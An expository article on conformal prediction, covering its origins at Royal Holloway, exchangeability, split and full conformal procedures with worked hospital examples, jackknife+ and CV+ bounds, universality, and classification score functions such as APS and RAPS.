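# Conformal prediction and distribution-free uncertainty guarantees for AI outputs

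## Prediction sets, the basic terms and the origin of the method

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of candidate answers, with a limit, fixed in advance, on how often the set will miss the true answer. It needs past cases with known answers, and it assumes that new cases resemble them in a precise sense called exchangeability. It makes no other assumptions about the data or the model. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed it in the late 1990s.

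Medical diagnosis was one of the problems they had in mind. Gammerman's *Machine Learning* (2025), the reissue of a lecture from the 1990s, describes several programs that learned from the records of 6,387 patients with abdominal pain in Scotland. Each record held 135 yes-or-no symptoms and one of nine diagnoses. The best program, a simple Bayesian one, was right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. Such a program also computes a probability for each disease. Suppose it gives a new patient a 95% probability of appendicitis. Nothing guarantees that 95 in 100 patients who get that answer have appendicitis, though a doctor would like to read it that way. The Bayesian program assumes that symptoms are independent of one another given the disease, and its probabilities are only as reliable as that assumption. Neural networks don't need the assumption,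 but their probabilities are no better justified. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat them as a heuristic that may be badly overfit to the training data.

Conformal prediction leaves the program unchanged but gives the doctor a prediction set instead of one disease with a number attached. A prediction set is a list of possible diseases, such as {appendicitis} for one patient and {appendicitis, dyspepsia, perforated ulcer} for another. The method guarantees that at least 95% of the lists, or whatever share the doctor asked for, will contain the right disease. With a decent program, the lists are short when the symptoms are clear and longer when they are not.

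The guarantee alone is easy to meet, since a list of all nine diseases always contains the right one. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out that a set holding every possibility is perfectly reliable but uninformative. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, distinguish two properties. A method is valid if its sets contain the truth as often as promised, and efficient if the sets are small. Conformal prediction ensures validity for any model, good or bad, but how small the sets are depends on the model.

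### Coverage and calibrated probability

A prediction set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer. Coverage is easy to confuse with calibration. A model's probabilities are calibrated if outcomes given a 95% probability occur 95% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Coverage of 95% is an average over all patients, not just those given a particular probability, and it doesn't determine which prediction sets miss the true answer.

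If a model's probabilities were exactly right, coverage would come free: add diseases to the list from the most likely downwards until their probabilities sum to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this recipe and then explain why it fails in practice, which is that real models' probabilities are not exactly right. Conformal prediction obtains the coverage without repairing the probabilities. (The vocabulary is unlucky here. Conformal prediction uses a "calibration set", but the output of the procedure is a set with known coverage, and the model's probabilities stay as uncalibrated as they were.)

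In a passage headed "Confidence says less than probability", Shafer and Vovk acknowledge that 95% confidence is a weaker claim than 95% probability. They think of a probability as an offer to bet, so 95% means accepting either side at odds of 19 to 1. Before any data arrive, the user of a valid method can safely make that offer on the event that the prediction set will contain the truth. But if there are only two possible labels, a set that contains both is certain to be right, and an empty set, which can also occur, is certain to be wrong. Nobody who had seen either set would still offer 19 to 1. The 95% describes the procedure before anyone sees the data, as it does for the confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937. Shafer and Vovk still consider it useful, because a user can know that 95% of the predictions are correct without being able to claim 95% probability for each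 one.

### Exchangeability

Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order, meaning that $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ has the same distribution as $(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ for every permutation $\sigma$. For example, if four cards numbered 1 to 4 are shuffled and dealt in a row, the cards are exchangeable because each of the 24 possible orders has probability 1/24. They are not independent, because the second card has a 1 in 4 chance of being the 4 before the deal, but no chance once the first card turns out to be the 4.

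Independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated rolls of the same die, are also exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption. Noon temperatures in London from January to July are not exchangeable, however much data is collected, because a rising series is much more likely than the same numbers in reverse.

The coverage guarantee follows from what exchangeability implies about ranks. The last of the four cards has exactly a 1/4 chance of being the highest, and we can know this without seeing the numbers. Similarly, if 99 past patients and a new one are exchangeable, and each has a number measuring how badly the program did on them, then, barring ties, the new patient's number has a 5% chance of being among the five largest of the hundred.

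For infinite sequences, exchangeability is hardly weaker than independence, because by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones. The difference can be large for finite sequences. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) gives the example of a random permutation of the numbers from 1 to N. A well-shuffled pack of cards dealt to the end is such a permutation. It is exchangeable, but it never repeats a card, whereas 52 independent draws from a full pack would avoid a repeat with probability below one in $10^{21}$. A test for independent draws would therefore reject it. Even so, assuming independence instead of exchangeability does little to shrink prediction sets. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman proved, as Vovk recounts, that one can convert any method valid for independent draws into a conformal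 one without losing much efficiency.

The more serious worry is that real data may not even be exchangeable. Leibniz objected to Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory, that causes change and so probabilities do too. Vovk quotes the objection with sympathy. He writes that his views have gradually changed on whether independent draws are a good starting point for a theory of prediction, and that he is still uncertain.

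### The working vocabulary

The hospital sets aside $n$ patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records were not used to train the program. These labelled examples are the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest 500 as a moderate size.

For each of these patients, the hospital computes a nonconformity score (score for short), a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the input according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the program assigned to the disease. The doctor picks an error level $\alpha$, the error rate he or she is willing to accept. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the threshold is roughly the value that 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed (the exact formula adds a small correction that depends on $n$). The prediction set for a new patient contains every disease that scores at or below the threshold.

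If the threshold is 0.85, a disease stays on the list when its probability is at least 0.15. For a patient to whom the program assigns 0.80 for appendicitis and 0.12 for dyspepsia, the list contains only appendicitis. For another patient, whose three most likely diseases have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.17, the list contains all three.

Write $X_{n+1}$ for the new patient's symptoms, $Y_{n+1}$ for the true disease and $C(X_{n+1})$ for the prediction set. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, then

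$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This guarantee is called marginal coverage because the probability is an average over the random draw of both the hospital's calibration set and the new patient. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every distribution of the data. It also holds at any $n$, whereas many classical statistical guarantees hold only approximately, for large samples.

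Language models need a few more terms because their answers are free text rather than one of nine labels. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. The model generates its reply piece by piece, with some randomness at each step, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Each reply is called a sampled answer. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the material it should rest on. Checking thousands of statements by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade them. If the judge's grades serve as the labels in the calibration set, its mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

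### From random sequences to predictions

Statisticians had made guarantees about the next observation long before conformal prediction. In 1900 Emanuel Czuber's students drew balls from an urn and recorded how often a certain ball came up in each hundred draws. Shafer and Vovk reprint their first 19 counts, which run from 10 to 22. A rule that Ronald Fisher published in 1935, which assumes that the counts follow a normal distribution, predicts with 95% confidence that the twentieth will lie between 10 and 23. Ranks alone also give a prediction, without assuming a normal distribution. If all twenty counts are exchangeable, the last one falls below the smallest of the others with probability at most 1/20, and above the largest with probability at most 1/20, so the range from 10 to 22 contains it with probability at least 90%. The twentieth count was 16. Samuel Wilks used similar reasoning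 to work out tolerance regions in 1941, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, count them among the method's precursors.

Both ranges are wide because they use only earlier counts. The idea that made it possible to use a learning algorithm in the argument came from more abstract work, which attempted to define what makes a single sequence random.

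A fair coin is as likely to produce fifty heads followed by fifty tails as any particular jumbled sequence of fifty heads and fifty tails, yet only the first looks contrived. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov explained the difference by how briefly each sequence can be described. A very short computer program can pick out the first from all the sequences with fifty heads, but for a typical jumbled one, no program is much shorter than a list of where the heads fall. Per Martin-Löf restated this in terms of statistical tests. A test assigns each sequence a p-value, a number that is 0.01 or lower with probability at most 0.01 if the sequence really is random, and similarly at every other level. A sequence counts as random to the extent that no computable test gives it a very small p-value. Martin-Löf showed that one universal test is, up to a constant factor, as severe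 as any other.

Vovk became Kolmogorov's student in 1980. He noticed that Kolmogorov's definition of a "Bernoulli sequence" compares a sequence only with its own rearrangements, so it defines exchangeability, although the name suggests independent tosses. The observation remained a point about the foundations of probability until the summer of 1996, when Vovk joined Gammerman's new machine-learning group at Royal Holloway alongside Vladimir Vapnik, an inventor of the support vector machine. Vapnik routinely assumed independent draws, often without mentioning it. Vovk had thought this assumption too narrow to take seriously, but he came to see it as the most basic one in machine learning.

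Combining the two gives a prediction method. It adds the new patient, with a trial diagnosis, to the sequence of past examples and tests whether the whole sequence still looks random. Diagnoses that make it look non-random are implausible, and the rest form the prediction set. The universal test would be ideal for this, but no computer can run it, so the group had to use a particular, computable test instead.

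*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that later went online, uses a support vector machine to measure how far a prediction can be trusted. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary whose position is determined by a few examples on or near it, called support vectors. The method adds the new point to the data twice, once under each label, and counts the support vectors each time. For example, there might be 801 points, including the new one, which is one of 40 support vectors when labelled "7". If "7" were correct, the new point would be exchangeable with the other 800, and the chance of finding it among those 40 would be 40/801, about 5%. So either "7" is wrong or something fairly unlikely has happened. The paper calls this fraction the "incertitude" of predicting the other label. At an incertitude of 5%, it explains, a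 wrong prediction is as likely as winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair lottery.

They tested it on handwritten digits from the US mail, telling 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. Incertitudes were typically between 5% and 10%. The new algorithm, which chose the label with the highest confidence, made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made only one error. The remedy was to predict the label with the ordinary machine and use the new procedure only to calculate confidence. Conformal prediction has kept these two steps separate ever since.

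The 1998 method scored each example by whether it was a support vector, so the score was in effect either 1 or 0, and the method could handle only two classes. Papers from 1999, with Craig Saunders as an additional co-author, moved to p-values and graded scores, but the procedure still had to retrain the model for every trial label of every new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman published the split version, which trains the model once and computes the threshold from held-back examples. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while he was writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book came out in 2005.

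### Why the method spread late

The essentials were all in print by 2005, but for years only a small group of researchers worked on the subject. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) dates the surge in interest to the last ten years or so. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and other statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University helped drive this growth. From about 2013 they recast the method in the terms of mainstream statistics, and their 2018 treatment of regression is widely used. The tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, first posted in 2021, gave practitioners a few lines of code to copy. Angelopoulos and Bates then joined Rina Foygel Barber in writing the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, which Cambridge University Press is to publish.

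The present interest in conformal prediction probably came from a change in the models. Good expositors do not explain its timing, and neither does a drop in computation, since the split version had already removed most of the computation in 2002. Statisticians who fitted a linear regression had textbook intervals and could argue about whether the assumptions held, but deep neural networks had no such theory. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the interest to the method's ability to attach a finite-sample guarantee to contemporary learning algorithms, which have mostly resisted direct analysis. The method needs only the model's outputs. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, the introduction to a Royal Society theme issue, add that the original version requires constant retraining,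 which is infeasible for deep networks, so the split version, long a computational convenience, became a necessity. Holding back a few hundred examples also takes little from the data used to train such a network.

Nguyen and colleagues list uses of conformal methods that are now quite ordinary. AstraZeneca has used them to reduce the number of compounds it must test in the laboratory, and the *Washington Post* has used them to forecast ranges of likely results on election nights. Their use with language models is newer, but a review in the same theme issue already covers 106 papers on the subject.

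## Computing a valid threshold: split and full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the version in everyday use, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data, and fix a score $s(x, y)$ based on it.
2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ calibration examples with its true answer, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, $\hat q$.
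4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep those at or below the threshold: $C(X_{n+1}) = \{y : s(X_{n+1}, y) \le \hat q\}$.

Suppose the hospital has only nine calibration patients and accepts an error level of 0.2. The score is again one minus the probability that the program gave to the right disease, and the nine scores, in order, are

$$0.04,\ 0.09,\ 0.15,\ 0.22,\ 0.31,\ 0.38,\ 0.52,\ 0.71,\ 0.93.$$

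Since $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.71, and the prediction set includes every disease with a probability of at least 0.29. For a new patient, the program assigns a probability of 0.48 to appendicitis, 0.33 to dyspepsia, 0.11 to a perforated ulcer and 0.08 to the other six diseases together. The first three score 0.52, 0.67 and 0.89, and the rest score higher, so the prediction set is {appendicitis, dyspepsia}. If no disease had reached 0.29, the set would have been empty, which would count as a miss towards the 20% that the hospital accepted.

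### Why the true answer usually survives

Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. The ten patients (nine old, one new) are exchangeable, and the hospital fixed the score before looking at any of them, so their ten scores are exchangeable too. The score of the new patient's true disease is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The list contains the true disease exactly when this score is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores. That happens when at most seven calibration scores lie below it, which is to say when its rank among all ten is 8 or less. The probability is 8/10. For general $n$ and $\alpha$, as long as $k$ is at most $n$, the same argument gives

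$$\mathbb{P}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This is the whole proof. It makes no use of how good the program is or how the symptoms are distributed.

Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, so without ties the coverage is also at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. With 500 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%. The upper bound means that the sets are no larger than the model's errors require, but it puts no fixed limit on their size.

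When scores can tie, the distribution of their ranks depends on the distribution of the data. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, gives the example of 100 independent draws that are each 0 or 1, where the number sharing each rank depends on the probability of a 1. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and makes every order equally likely again. The lower bound holds even with ties, because a candidate whose score equals the threshold stays in the set, but the upper bound can fail. For example, if every candidate gets the same score, every set contains all the candidates and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage can exceed the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the others. They also describe a randomised version, which keeps borderline candidates only some of the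 time and has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$. Angelopoulos and Bates say that most practitioners ignore it.

The easiest way to break the guarantee is to let the calibration examples influence the score. Kuchibhotla shows this using an average as the model. If we set aside three of several exchangeable numbers and subtract the average of the others from each, the three differences are still exchangeable, because none of the three affected the average. This corresponds to split conformal prediction. If we instead average all the numbers but the last and subtract that average from every number, the differences are not exchangeable. With four independent training values of variance $\sigma^2$, the differences have variance $0.75\sigma^2$ for the training values and $1.25\sigma^2$ for the new one, so a threshold computed from the training values would usually be too low.

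An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a less obvious mistake. A user has two models, both fitted on other data, and uses the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The $1-\alpha$ coverage guarantee then no longer holds, because this choice favours the calibration examples over the new one.

If the training data are independent of the calibration and test cases, they may come from another hospital or decade, because only the calibration patients and the new patient need to be exchangeable. A hospital can therefore calibrate a program that somebody else trained, as long as its calibration patients weren't among the training records.

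### The extra one, and the smallest useful calibration set

The $n+1$ in the formula matters a good deal when there are few calibration examples. Suppose there are ten calibration scores and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The formula gives $k = \lceil 9.9 \rceil = 10$, so the threshold is the largest of the ten. The new score is an eleventh number, and its chance of ranking among the lowest ten of eleven is 10/11, about 91%. Using $n$ instead of $n+1$ would set the threshold at the ninth smallest score. Nine of the ten calibration scores lie at or below that threshold, but the new score would do so with probability only 9/11, about 82%.

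The correction can also be read as counting the new case as a miss in advance. The threshold is the smallest value at which the number of misses on the calibration set, plus one, is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. With 500 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, this allows 49 misses, compared with 50 without the correction.

Below a certain $n$ there is no room for even the one imaginary miss. The position $k$ is at most $n$ only if $\alpha(n+1) \ge 1$, that is, if

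$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

With fewer examples, $k$ equals $n+1$, no calibration score has that position, and by convention the threshold is infinite. The prediction set then contains every possible answer. An error level of 0.1 needs at least 9 calibration examples, 0.05 needs 19, 0.01 needs 99, and one in a million needs 999,999. Without ties, the new score exceeds all $n$ calibration scores with probability $1/(n+1)$, however good the model is, so even the largest calibration score is not a safe threshold for errors rarer than that. (At the minimum, the threshold is simply the largest score, which varies a lot from one calibration set to another.)

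### Full conformal prediction

Examples in the calibration set can't help to fit the model, which is a real loss when there are few of them. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses all $n$ examples both to fit the model and to set the threshold. It avoids the trouble with averages described above by letting the new example take part in the fit as well. Nobody knows its true answer yet, so the procedure tries every candidate $y$ in turn:

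1. Add the new input to the data with $y$ as its answer.
2. Refit the model on all $n+1$ examples.
3. Compute the scores of all $n+1$ examples under the refitted model, $S_1^y, \dots, S_{n+1}^y$.
4. Keep $y$ if $S_{n+1}^y$ is at or below the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores, with the same $k$ as before.

Suppose four past patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4, 6 and 8 days. The model predicts the average, the score is the distance from it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Then $k$ is 4, and a trial value is excluded only if it is farther from the average than all four past values. With a trial value of 15 days, the average of the five numbers is 7. The trial value is 8 days from the average and the past values are at most 5 days from it, so 15 is excluded. With a trial value of 9 days, the average is 5.8. The trial value is 3.2 days from the average, but the 2-day stay is 3.8 days from it, so 9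 is kept. Repeating this for all values gives the interval from 0 to 10 days. Split conformal prediction could not be used with these data, because at this error level it needs four examples for calibration alone, leaving none to fit the model.

The guarantee holds even though almost all of these refits use a wrong answer, because coverage depends only on whether the true answer is accepted when it is tested. In that refit, all $n+1$ examples are genuine and the fitting procedure treats them alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies.

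Steps 3 and 4 amount to computing a conformal p-value for each candidate,

$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i^y \ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1},$$

which is the share of the $n+1$ scores that are at least as large as the candidate's own. The prediction set contains the candidates with $p^y > \alpha$. In the example, 15 days has a p-value of 1/5 and 9 days has 2/5. The 40/801 in the 1998 support vector paper was a p-value of this kind.

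This is a permutation test whose statistic is the score of the last example. The test computes the statistic on the data in their original order and in every other order, and rejects exchangeability if few of the other orders give a value as large. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* takes the hypothesis under test to be the exchangeability of the whole sequence of $n+1$ examples, while some authors describe it as $Y_{n+1} = y$. Testing exchangeability is close to the method's origin in tests of randomness. On this view, coverage needs no separate proof because it restates that the test rejects exchangeable data with probability at most $\alpha$.

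### Why the fit must ignore the order

Five examples can be ordered in 120 ways, but the hospital example needed only five comparisons for each trial value. The average of five numbers is the same in any order, so the statistic depends only on which example comes last. This is why the standard condition is that the fitting procedure be symmetric, meaning that reordering the data doesn't change the fitted model.

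If the fit depends on the order of the examples, five comparisons are not enough, and coverage can fall to zero. In an extreme case, a program memorises every example except the last. All past patients then get a score of zero, and the prediction set contains only the program's prediction, which may be wrong every time. Neural networks usually process their training examples in some order, so they are not symmetric on their own. Shuffling the examples randomly before fitting makes them symmetric in the sense the proof needs.

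Symmetry in the fitting procedure saves computation but is not strictly necessary for validity. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* points out that a permutation test is valid for any statistic, so a user could get a valid set from any fitting procedure by refitting the model for every order of the data. With 20 past examples and one new one, that would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ fits per candidate.

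Full conformal prediction requires a lot of computation even with a symmetric fit. Nine diseases and 100 new patients require 900 fits, where split conformal prediction needs one. If the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so refitting for each one is impossible. Linear regression avoids this problem because every residual changes linearly with the candidate value $y$. The p-value can then change only where the size of the new example's residual crosses that of another, and solving $2n$ simple equations gives the exact set. Related shortcuts exist for nearest-neighbour regression and for ridge and the lasso, two common variants of linear regression.

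For other models, people usually try a grid of values. Angelopoulos and colleagues find that this generally works but has no distribution-free guarantee, because the proof relies on trying the true answer, which is rarely on the grid. Rounding the past answers to the same grid before each fit restores the guarantee, though a coarse grid makes the model less accurate.

### Jackknife+ and CV+

Cross-validation offers a compromise for numerical answers. The ordinary version divides the data into $K$ folds and fits $K$ models, each with one fold left out. It records how far each model's predictions are from the true answers in its left-out fold. The final interval is the prediction of a model fitted to all the data, plus or minus a distance at least as large as a share $1-\alpha$ of the recorded errors. When every fold is a single example, statisticians call this the jackknife.

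The leave-one-out method usually works well, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which its interval never contains the true answer. The true answer is always 0, and the learning algorithm predicts 0 if it has an even number of training examples and 1 if it has an odd number. With 101 examples, each leave-one-out model is trained on 100, predicts 0 and makes no error. The final model is trained on all 101 and predicts 1, with an interval of zero width. This algorithm is unrealistic, but a distribution-free guarantee has to hold for it too. The method fails here because it measures the errors of models trained on one fewer example than the final model, and those models are not guaranteed to behave like the final one.

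The jackknife+ removes the final model. Write $\hat f_{-i}$ for the model fitted without example $i$, and $S_i = |Y_i - \hat f_{-i}(X_i)|$ for its error on that example. Each of the $n$ models predicts the new answer, and the interval is

$$\Big[\, k\text{-th largest of } \hat f_{-i}(X_{n+1}) - S_i,\ \ k\text{-th smallest of } \hat f_{-i}(X_{n+1}) + S_i \,\Big].$$

The comparison is now fair because $\hat f_{-i}$ was trained on neither example $i$ nor the new one. In the odd-and-even case the interval is just {0}, which is correct. For the four hospital stays it is 0 to 10 days, the same as under full conformal prediction, and computing it takes only four fits. CV+ leaves out one of $K$ folds at a time instead of one example, so it needs $K$ fits.

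However, the comparison is fair only within each pair, and the proven coverage drops from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. The proof compares every pair of the $n+1$ examples. A model fitted without either example scores both, and the one with the larger error wins. The interval misses the new answer only if the new example wins at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its comparisons. By exchangeability, the probability of this equals the expected share of the $n+1$ examples that win that often.

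If a single model scored everybody, the results would follow one ranking, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the players could win that often. With a different model for each pair, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, which leaves room for more frequent winners. A count shows how many. Let there be $N$ players, $m$ of whom win at least $(1-\alpha)N$ matches each. Together these $m$ players can win at most $m^2/2$ matches among themselves and $m(N-m)$ against everyone else. So

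$$m(1-\alpha)N \le \frac{m^2}{2} + m(N-m), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m \le 2\alpha N.$$

More careful counting would not remove the factor of 2. With ten players and $\alpha = 0.4$, seven of them can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next three and all three outsiders. Each of the seven then has six wins, enough to count as a frequent winner, whereas under a single ranking only four players could have at least six. Real learning algorithms seldom produce results like this, and Angelopoulos and colleagues report that coverage in practice is generally at least $1-\alpha$. A user who needs guaranteed 90% coverage from the jackknife+ still has to run it at $\alpha = 0.05$ and accept wider intervals.

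| Method | Model fits | Examples in each fit | Proven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | those not held back | $1-\alpha$ |
| Full | one per candidate, for every new case | all $n$ and the new one | $1-\alpha$ |
| Jackknife+ | $n$ | $n-1$ | $1-2\alpha$ |
| CV+ with $K$ folds | $K$ | $n - n/K$ | at least $1-2\alpha-2/\sqrt{n}$ |

The last entry is a simple bound that holds for any number of equal folds. The exact result is often better. For ten folds, 400 independent examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is about 76%, compared with 70% from the simple bound.

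### Universality

Within a large class of methods, only full conformal prediction can give this guarantee, so no quite different method in the class could give it with smaller sets. The class consists of procedures that turn past examples and a new input into a prediction set and ignore the order of the past examples. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes a proof that any such procedure with coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every exchangeable distribution is identical to full conformal prediction with some symmetric score.

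In the proof, an example scores 1 if the procedure, run on all the other examples, would miss its answer, and 0 otherwise. Randomly shuffling any $n+1$ examples makes them exchangeable, so the procedure misses the last one with probability at most $\alpha$. Each example is equally likely to be last, so at most a share $\alpha$ of them can score 1. At least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ examples therefore score 0, so full conformal prediction keeps exactly the candidates that score 0, which are the answers the original procedure included.

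*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* derives the result from much older theory by Jerzy Neyman, Erich Lehmann, Henry Scheffé and others. A test that is valid for every exchangeable distribution must also be valid within each unordered collection of examples, where only their order is random. It is therefore a permutation test, and the prediction set it yields is conformal. This argument also covers procedures that depend on the order of the past examples, but only if "conformal" includes the computationally intensive version that compares all $(n+1)!$ orders.

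The theorem leaves methods a lot of freedom because the score can be almost anything. For example, the jackknife+ with a symmetric algorithm must be full conformal prediction at error level $2\alpha$, with a score that is far from obvious. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a user who is unhappy with the size of the sets should look for a better score rather than another distribution-free method.

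Universality also means that the minimum calibration size applies to any method with this guarantee that ignores the order of the examples and doesn't randomise. A conformal p-value is never below $1/(n+1)$, because the candidate's own score always counts. If $n$ is below $1/\alpha - 1$, every p-value is above $\alpha$, so every candidate stays in the set.

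## Choosing and training the score function

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, even a random one. Suppose the hospital ignores symptoms and gives each disease a random score. The true disease's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so at an error level of 0.1 that disease stays on the list about 90% of the time. Every other disease does too, so the average list contains about eight of the nine. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score the most important choice a user of the method makes, because it determines whether the sets are useful.

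The usual measure of a score function's usefulness is the average number of answers in its prediction sets, where smaller is better. Coverage doesn't help to compare scores because, as Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, any departure from the promised level comes from chance or a faulty implementation. Comparing average sizes is only fair if all the scores use the same model. The average also doesn't show whether the sets are larger for harder cases. A program that always lists the three most likely diseases may have a good average, but the doctor can't tell from the length of the list whether a patient is a hard case.

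### Scores for classification

Three scores account for most of the work on classification. The simplest, used so far, is one minus the probability of the label. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed in 2020, add up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the ranking. If $\hat\pi_{(1)} \ge \hat\pi_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the sorted probabilities and the candidate $y$ has rank $r$, then

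$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \hat\pi_{(1)} + \dots + \hat\pi_{(r)}, \qquad s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) + \lambda \max(0,\, r - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

The table applies them to one patient, with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ for each rank after the second.

| Rank of disease | Probability | One minus probability | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
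| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

Each score needs its own threshold from the calibration set. If the thresholds were 0.92, 0.96 and 1.10, the lists would contain three, six and four diseases, respectively.

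Using one minus the probability as the score gives the smallest sets on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, a condition that *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) states. Adding a disease to any patient's list lengthens it by one entry and raises coverage in proportion to the disease's probability. A disease with probability 0.20 adds five times as much coverage as one with 0.04, whichever patients they belong to, so a single cut-off for all patients reaches 90% coverage with the fewest entries. The drawback is that a patient whose symptoms fit no disease well may have none above the cut-off and so get an empty list, even though these cases are the hardest.

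APS instead aims to give every patient a list with about the same total probability, so hard cases get longer lists. No score can guarantee exact coverage for every individual input, as a later section explains. According to *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025), APS covers different subgroups of the data better than the score of one minus the probability, but produces larger sets.

If the program gives the correct disease a probability of 0.97, the version of APS in the table oddly scores it 0.97, which counts as a very poor fit. Romano and colleagues multiplied the candidate's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1, which reduces the problem, though their purpose was to get exact coverage from a model whose probabilities are perfect. Boman shows that calibration makes the random number unnecessary, and that replacing it with a small constant consistently gives smaller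 sets. Correct first guesses then all score close to zero.

### Set sizes on ImageNet and since

The penalty in RAPS came out of experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) compared scores on nine image classifiers, with 20,000 calibration images and 20,000 test images in each trial. With the ResNet-152 network and 90% coverage, APS sets averaged 10.4 labels and RAPS sets averaged 2.11. Even lists of a nearly fixed length were shorter than APS sets, averaging 2.63 labels. With the Inception network, the averages were 89.1 for APS and 5.32 for RAPS.

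A classifier assigns tiny probabilities to hundreds of unlikely classes, and their order is mostly noise. When the true class is one of these, its APS score is close to 1. Enough such cases raise the threshold, which makes the prediction sets for other images large too. The penalty raises the scores of low-ranked classes so much that few sets include them.

A strong penalty can leave the larger sets with low coverage, though, and the average size doesn't show this. With a penalty of 0.1 per rank after the fifth, sets of 7 to 10 labels contained the true class only 71% of the time. Without a penalty, the largest sets contained it 97% of the time and the smallest 88%. Penalties between 0.001 and 0.01 gave more even coverage but larger sets, averaging about 4 to 7 labels instead of fewer than 3. The penalty must also be chosen on data other than the final calibration set, for the same reason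 as when choosing between two models. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to split the calibration data again.

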